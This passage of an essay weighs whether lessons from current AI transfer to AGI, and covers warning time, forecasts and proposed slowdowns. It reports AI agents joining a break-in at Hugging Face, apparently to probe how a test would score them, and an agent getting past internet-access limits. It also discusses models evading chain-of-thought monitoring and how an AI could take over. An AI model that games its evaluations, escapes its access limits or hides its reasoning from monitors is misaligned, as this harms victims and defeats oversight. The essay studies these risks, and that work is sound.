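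A reply to Barak's post describes a harder case. Suppose every AI above some level of ability, *X*, can reliably hide its aims, and AI can take over only above a much higher level, *Y*. Researchers could then catch and study only AIs below *X*, and would have to apply what they learned all the way up to *Y*. The AIs they caught would also be unrepresentative, because they would be the ones bad at hiding. If *X* is higher than *Y*, Barak is right that failures will stay visible until AI becomes dangerous enough to take over. Nobody knows which level is higher, and continuous progress is compatible with either order.

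Visible failures also help only if people respond to them properly. Another participant in the discussion thought companies would notice a problem, be unable to afford to stop using the model, and patch it so that the failure became rarer and harder to detect. They would then build a more capable model and repeat the process. Barak agrees that people might explain failures away, though he does not expect the failures to be invisible. He also accepts that, once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause almost unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once. So he and Yudkowsky agree that something like After could exist, but disagree about how much people will have learned by then.

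### Similar in the relevant respects

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a simpler objection in an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky. He granted that a period in which mistakes are fatal differs from one in which they are not, but said the two might still be similar in the relevant ways, just as a machine built in America usually still works in Australia.

This standard, which replaced the original argument's premise 4 (that only direct experience is relevant), has to be applied to one safety method at a time. Asking a model about its intentions works only if the model answers honestly, and an AI with a real chance to take over might have a new reason to lie. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building depends much less on the AI's goals, so tests done Before should be a better guide. But physical limits still depend on people. MIRI's essay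 quotes a 2015 blog post in which Sam Altman doubted that isolated computers and similar precautions would stop anything except accidents, because humans would always be the weak link.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, several participants conclude that the real dispute is a matter of degree. One says that Yudkowsky thinks a single relevant difference would probably be fatal, while Shlegeris must think either that it would take more than one or that such differences are less likely. Yudkowsky does not claim that earlier systems teach people nothing, and his critics mostly accept that some future attempt will be the first on which everything depends. Analogies to space probes, mushrooms and machines shipped to Australia can't settle how much carries over from one AI to another.

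A reader commenting on *Irretrievability* adds that one success would not be enough, because developers would go on to build more systems that could also fail fatally. If each of 50 generations carried an independent 2% risk of irreversible disaster, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each generation, the chance would level off at about 96%, however many generations followed. Lessons from earlier systems would therefore have to keep lowering the risk from one generation to the next, rather than just holding it steady.

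### What evidence would change minds

In the discussion of his post, Barak asked what evidence from current AI would make Yudkowsky less worried. Someone else suggested near-zero failure on safety tests that are within a model's abilities. For example, models would hardly ever lie in their reasoning or delete a user's code. Their alternative was a complete understanding of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a 2019 model and tiny by current standards. They said such results would probably not change their overall view, but would make the optimists' plans more plausible.

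But near-zero failure could mean either that developers have solved the problem or that they have trained models to fail only when nobody can tell. Barak calls Yudkowsky and Soares's view "anti empirical" because it seems to let them dismiss any good result as belonging to Before. That complaint is reasonable for evidence from behaviour, but evidence about mechanisms should be harder for them to dismiss. Researchers might, for example, develop a theory of how a model's aims change as it gains new abilities and opportunities, and use it to make surprising predictions about the next model that prove correct for several generations in a row. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own standards, that should count for a good deal, since they blame the lack of such a theory for much of the danger.

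Barak's view is easier to test. He does not expect a safety technique that works to fail completely after one more training run. If that happened, or if researchers discovered that several generations of models had been hiding the same aim, he should become much more pessimistic. Safety problems that worsened steadily would not refute him, because he thinks they may well grow with scale and wants researchers to keep measuring them.

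Barak is less convincing on the possibility that superintelligence will need a completely different method. He says people should then expect it to take longer and worry less about current systems. But a new method could come soon, and developers could combine it with everything current models can already do. His experience with current models would then be least useful for understanding the new systems, which is where he would most need it.

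### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the kind of event Barak predicted. The failure had a real victim but fell far short of catastrophe, and people could study it afterwards. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to take over the world.

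The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. A week's delay was tolerable here, but it would be less tolerable with systems that could do more damage in that time.

According to Pachocki, the agents in this incident kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. So only some of the training carried over to the new situation, even within the same generation of models. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's third premise, since a change of circumstances was enough to undo part of the training. But the agents were not hiding their aims and waiting for a better opportunity, so the incident is weak evidence for the more frightening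 scenario in which AIs do that.

Pachocki describes a weakness in each of the two main ways of training models to behave well. In the first, developers reward good behaviour while the model learns to achieve goals, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In the second, they try to build on good behaviour the model has already learned from human writing. If they then train it intensively on very difficult goals, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

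After July, OpenAI paused some of its training, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra, which Pachocki calls "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's improvements came from work long under way, so they are not clearly a result of learning from the break-in. Later that month, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access, and OpenAI paused more of its work. The company evidently responds to failures it can see, but by the end of September it had not shown that its responses were enough to prevent further failures.

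### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers are more likely to notice a model's hidden aims if they can see how it reaches its decisions. Reasoning models write out much of their working in text called a chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

The method depends on developers rewarding the model for its results but not for how its reasoning looks, so that it has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make that reasoning more presentable.

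In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Pachocki, Shah and other researchers from several companies recommended monitoring models' reasoning, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitoring worked on the reasoning models of the time, but warned that it "may be fragile" if developers changed how they trained models or even just kept scaling them up.

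The method was fragile. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning out of training. Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI's safety document for Astra confirms this account, and that monitoring is substantially less effective for Astra than for Sol.

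Astra's general capability was close to the trend, so this is probably the best evidence so far that a safety method can lose much of its value even when progress is continuous. It counts against the idea that continuous progress is enough for lessons to carry over well.

Researchers' knowledge of the method carried over well, even though the method itself did not. They had predicted that monitoring might weaken, designed tests to measure this, and noticed when it happened. Barak could fairly cite this as an example of the learning he expects.

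Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that losing monitoring is worse than losing an ordinary safeguard, because monitoring is one of the main ways developers would notice later failures. Similarly, losing the antenna was worse for Viking 1 than losing a camera would have been. The loss of monitoring is only partial so far, and Pachocki hopes to make up for some of it by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the network. He also concedes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and thinks one is unlikely to come soon without the help of more powerful AI. He thinks this makes testing even more important, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason not to build the systems that would need testing.

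### Continuity and transfer in one table

Progress can be continuous or discontinuous, and lessons from current AI can carry over well or badly in either case.

| | Lessons carry over well | Lessons carry over badly |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous progress | OpenAI since 2025; DeepMind's safety plan; Barak | Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which needs no jump; the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring |
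| Discontinuous progress | A better version of a familiar system, such as the chess program Deep Rybka 3 | OpenAI's earlier view; a sudden leap by a completely new method |

Some positions do not fit into one cell. Shlegeris's objection is only about the columns, since two periods could be alike in the relevant respects whether AI moved between them smoothly or in a leap. Yudkowsky and Soares would be at least as worried in the bottom row. LeCun belongs in the right column on how to build AGI, because he thinks it needs a method that language models lack, but he need not expect that method to bring a sudden jump. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now but expects abrupt changes that will make some safety methods useless, so he wants developers to use each release partly to work out when to stop.

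Pachocki is the hardest to place. His company's 2025 statement is in the top left, and he still relies on learning from each model, but what he reports about monitoring belongs in the top right. He may be describing different lessons, since what OpenAI learned about measuring its models has lasted better than what it learned about reading their reasoning.

The argument that nobody has relevant experience with AGI depends on the claim that lessons from current AI would not carry over to it. Someone who shows that AGI would be a leap still has to explain why those lessons would not carry over.

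## What follows for timing and urgency

Waiting to prepare for AGI until there is something more like it to study is safe only if a recognisable sign that AGI is near comes early enough. The time between that sign and AGI's arrival (the warning time) must be at least as long as adequate preparation takes (the lead time). People who say that nobody has relevant experience with AGI sometimes conclude that they can wait in this way.

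### How fast progress shortens the warning

A sudden jump would shorten the warning time because AI would skip some of the stages at which people might have noticed that AGI was close. Fast progress can also shorten it, even without a jump. Suppose people plan to start preparing when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working week (40 hours), and need to be ready when it can complete tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours). The longer tasks are 50 times as long, so people would have the time it takes for task length to double about 5.6 times to prepare.

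| Pattern of progress | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Length doubles every year | 5.6 years |
| Length doubles every 131 days, as on METR's tests since 2023 | 2 years |
| The same, but with a sudden jump worth three doublings | 11 months |
| Length doubles every two months, with no jump | 11 months |

The last two rows give the same warning, although only one of them contains a jump.

Nobody knows how long it would take to make AGI safe, and lead times for other measures vary widely. A company can restrict access to a model within a day, but the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

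Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend that governments choose observable triggers in advance for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing a several-week software project on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers are better than a vague sense that AGI is near, but they could come late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) projects that AI could do tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the present trend holds, and some forecasters expect fully automated AI research in the same year. If both are right, governments might have only months to respond after the software trigger is met. Sarma and colleagues recognise this problem and warn that annual assessments would be too slow.

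### What early work would achieve

A leap to AGI would make waiting more dangerous, but it would also make early preparation less useful. The less AGI resembles current AI, the less today's safety work is likely to help with it.

A simple model combines the two effects. Let *T* be the number of years until AGI, *W* the warning time in years, and *t* the transfer, meaning the share of work done before the sign that still applies to AGI. Work done after the sign counts in full. If people start now, then

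useful preparation = *t* × (*T* − *W*) + *W*

If they wait for the sign, they get only *W*. Here are two made-up cases in which AGI is ten years away.

| | Leap | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Years until AGI (*T*) | 10 | 10 |
| Warning time (*W*) | 1 | 5 |
| Transfer (*t*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Useful preparation if people wait | 1 year | 5 years |
| Useful preparation if people start now | 2.8 years | 9 years |

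Starting now adds 1.8 years of useful preparation if AGI arrives in a leap and 4 years if it arrives gradually. Which gain matters more depends on how long adequate preparation takes. If it takes two years, people facing a gradual approach can wait, but people facing a leap have to start now. If it takes seven, people facing a gradual approach have to start now, and people facing a leap will be unprepared whatever they do.

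If AGI is a leap, people could still improve their chances by choosing work that is likely to transfer to it. They would need a transfer of at least 0.44 to get five years of useful preparation in the first case. Protecting data centres from theft or deciding who can order a shutdown might transfer that well, since both would be useful for many kinds of AGI. Studying the quirks of one language model would probably transfer less well.

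The model leaves out several important things. Doubling the number of researchers might achieve more than doubling the time they have. Transfer would probably rise gradually as AI came closer to AGI, rather than jumping to 100% when the sign appeared. It could also be negative, because experience with weaker systems can make people overconfident, as de Havilland's tests of the Comet did. Early preparation takes resources, and some of it will be wasted if AGI is much further away than people think. The model also assumes that people recognise the sign and act on it at once. A government facing a leap would use up all its warning if it spent a year debating whether the sign was real.

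Nobody knows the values of *T*, *W* and *t* either. Someone who knew when AGI would arrive and how long preparation took could work out the latest safe date to start. Without that knowledge, AGI not feeling close is a poor reason to wait.

### The argument that it is too early

LeCun's turbojet comparison is an argument for waiting, because in his view nobody can make a machine safe before there is a design for it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist then at the Chinese company Baidu, made a similar argument in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

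In terms of the model, both men were saying that *t* was close to zero. If they were right, early work would achieve almost nothing, but waiting would be safe only if the warning time were at least as long as the lead time. Jet engines met that condition. Whittle applied for his patent in 1930 and first ran an engine in 1937, and airlines began to carry passengers in jets in 1952. That left 22 years to make the engines reliable, and no engine failure could kill more than a small number of people. LeCun's conclusion depends on AI developing gradually enough to allow something similar.

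The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses another of Russell's comparisons. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it immediately. Yudkowsky adds that anyone with a real reason to wait would have a schedule of what to start and how long before the landing to start it. This is a good test of the argument that it is too early to start, and LeCun partly meets it, since he at least says he is waiting for a design.

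The history of AI also suggests that early work can transfer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. The systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, tasks that have little in common with a chatbot's. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. Pachocki calls the method key to the early AI assistants. Waiting for a chatbot design before starting this research would have been a mistake, though that doesn't show the method will make AGI safe.

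Amodei now takes a position between LeCun's and Yudkowsky's. He thinks it was once too early to slow AI down, but no longer is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks current models are enough like the dangerous ones to be worth studying at length.

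### Whether there will be a clear sign

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay argues against the idea that people will know when to start preparing for AGI. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

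Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish, so they watch one another for a reaction and see only other people trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent alarm. There may be signs that AGI is near, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean.

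Yudkowsky also doubts that experts will see AGI coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky thinks "I don't see how to do it" feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

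If AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery, good forecasters could keep predicting that it is far off until it happens. A reader's comment on the essay illustrates this with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls it until it lands on 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The second prediction seems to have held for its two years, but language models scored about 90% before the end of 2019. The panelists had been much more confident that AGI was far away than they were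 about what AI could not do within two years.

Some people can still get a warning. By the autumn of 1942, Fermi's team could predict from a curve roughly when their reactor would start. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that only people close to the leading project have such knowledge. Almost everyone else learned about nuclear energy from the news of Hiroshima.

Something similar may be happening with AI. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came from an investigation inside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had not sped up, apart from one step. The acceleration became clear when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders got the warning late and without METR's analysis of what might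 slow progress down, which Anthropic redacted.

Yudkowsky noted in 2017 that leading researchers often cited the difficulty of their own work as a reason to think AGI was far off. Some of that work is now getting easier. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says several of its teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because AI agents handle much of that work. But more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in at least once. Optimists and sceptics can both find support in these figures, as Yudkowsky predicted.

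Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment has held up less well. The heads of the leading AI companies now say openly that very powerful AI may be close, and they don't seem to lose much standing by it. He did allow that this might happen shortly before the end. But people still don't agree that it is time to act, and a fire alarm would provide that agreement.

### Whether slow adoption allows time to adapt

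If organisations adopt even very capable AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people could wait for a powerful model to arrive and then prepare while its use spreads.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes this "normal technology" view as one of two schools of thought. If it is right, ordinary public policy should work. The other school expects superintelligence to arrive and spread faster than any earlier technology, in which case ordinary regulation probably cannot keep up. OpenAI recommends building up defences in either case, much as people built the field of cybersecurity after the internet arrived.

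OpenAI also predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 or later, but that daily life would feel surprisingly constant. A year after that prediction, Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, at least, OpenAI's forecast was about two years too late. Its prediction about daily life seems to have been more accurate, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how quickly society changes.

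Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to effects they observe. But slow adoption would give little warning of dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Dates for AGI and for automated AI research

Developers and forecasters now give dates near enough to make long lead times a serious problem. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that at least matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an employee of the safety organisation Redwood Research calls this the only official date from an AI company that they know of and is sceptical of it. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic has only a few months left. The Riemann proof is impressive, but it is a result in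 one discipline.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its dates several times. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had expected. By August the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

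METR's report then caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the group's shortest, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

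METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The range is wide and comes from one company, so it is a slightly weak basis for moving a forecast by more than a year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy benchmark tasks. He reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the only company METR's estimate covers. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI speeds up research without being able to finish long projects by itself.

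Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that or if it fails when AGI takes longer. This seems the most sensible way to use the forecasts. A laboratory that spent everything on an emergency in 2027 could have nothing left by 2029, and one that planned only for the 2030s might be unable to use its plan before AGI arrives.

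### Calls to slow down

If the warning time may be shorter than the lead time, people can either prepare faster or delay AGI. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow, but not halt, their progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents might do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

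Pachocki had written a few days earlier that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. But he thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research.

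Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on limits, then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders supported him. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

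In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei moved from general steps to proposed laws. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would exempt safety work. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the technology could do so much good. The second reason is personal for him, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

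Lifland (2026), replying to Amodei for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that AI companies should pause their research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. The two disagree mostly about how much extra time is needed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. Neither can point to a completed solution that would show how long it takes.

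According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November, to last until alignment and security are much better, and said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appeared earlier, is one of the best-known defenders of the view that AI will not arrive in a sudden leap, so people can evidently expect continuous progress without thinking there is plenty of time.

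### The pauses so far

Despite pauses over the summer and in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had also published figures on how well its models predict text during their main phase of training, and had proposed that companies use this measure to pace their progress.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that the company probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result. In November he announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei says that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait at least 14 days after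 training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable.

Lifland's group estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the transition, the group estimated delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. It estimated that the six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

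The last figure is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the postponed training run can start with better methods. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new AI model. These numbers come from a model with very wide uncertainty, but their order seems plausible.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's offer to slow down is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate, and he advises stopping the car.

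A driver in fog is safe if the car can stop within the distance the driver can see. The same rule applies to warning time and lead time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 90 to 50 km/h cuts it by about 70%, while slowing to 85 cuts it by about 11%. Whether either reduction is enough depends on how thick the fog is. Häggström imagines fog so thick that the driver can hardly see a hand in front of them, and no useful speed would be safe. Amodei must think people can see somewhat further.

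Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) raises the more practical objection that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's postponement. Only the company knew the original date, and only the company will decide when its security is good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company released new models in September and November while calling for a slower pace. Outside evaluators have now begun working inside Anthropic and may be able to check some of this, but their presence does not give them the power to enforce it.

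### Whether a pause buys experience or only time

In the model above, a year's delay before the sign adds *t* years of useful preparation, because *T* rises by one and *W* stays the same. A year's delay after the sign adds a full year, because both rise by one. If *t* is 0.2, the later delay adds five times as much useful preparation. Amodei's reason for slowing down in 2026 rather than 2023 is similar in form. But anyone who waits for the most valuable moment to pause may miss it, since the sign may be hard to recognise.

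A pause also stops the supply of new systems to study. Researchers could use it to learn more about current models, and Amodei says there is a great deal left to learn. But they could not learn directly about abilities that no current model has. Pachocki points out that progress on safety has often depended on progress in capability. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only when models began to reason in text. If that pattern continues, researchers would gain less and less new experience as a long pause went on.

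Pausing at each stage of development would avoid some of this problem. Researchers would probably learn more about AGI from studying four successive models for six months each than from studying one model for two years, because the later models would resemble AGI more closely. But one of those models might already be too dangerous to build, and in Lifland's view, companies would not know beforehand which one.

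Other kinds of preparation need time more than they need new models. Diplomats can negotiate a treaty, and engineers can secure a data centre, without seeing the next generation of AI. Lifland's case for an immediate pause depends largely on time for this kind of preparation, since he wants the pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if studying current models taught researchers nothing about AGI.

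Anthropic's postponed training run mainly gives the company more time to protect and align its next model. Its 14-day wait lets safety researchers use each new model before capability researchers do, which gives them a little experience with the most advanced system available. Lifland also values the wait as practice. No group of AI companies has observed a 90-day waiting period together, and one company's attempt at 14 days will be the closest experience anyone has.
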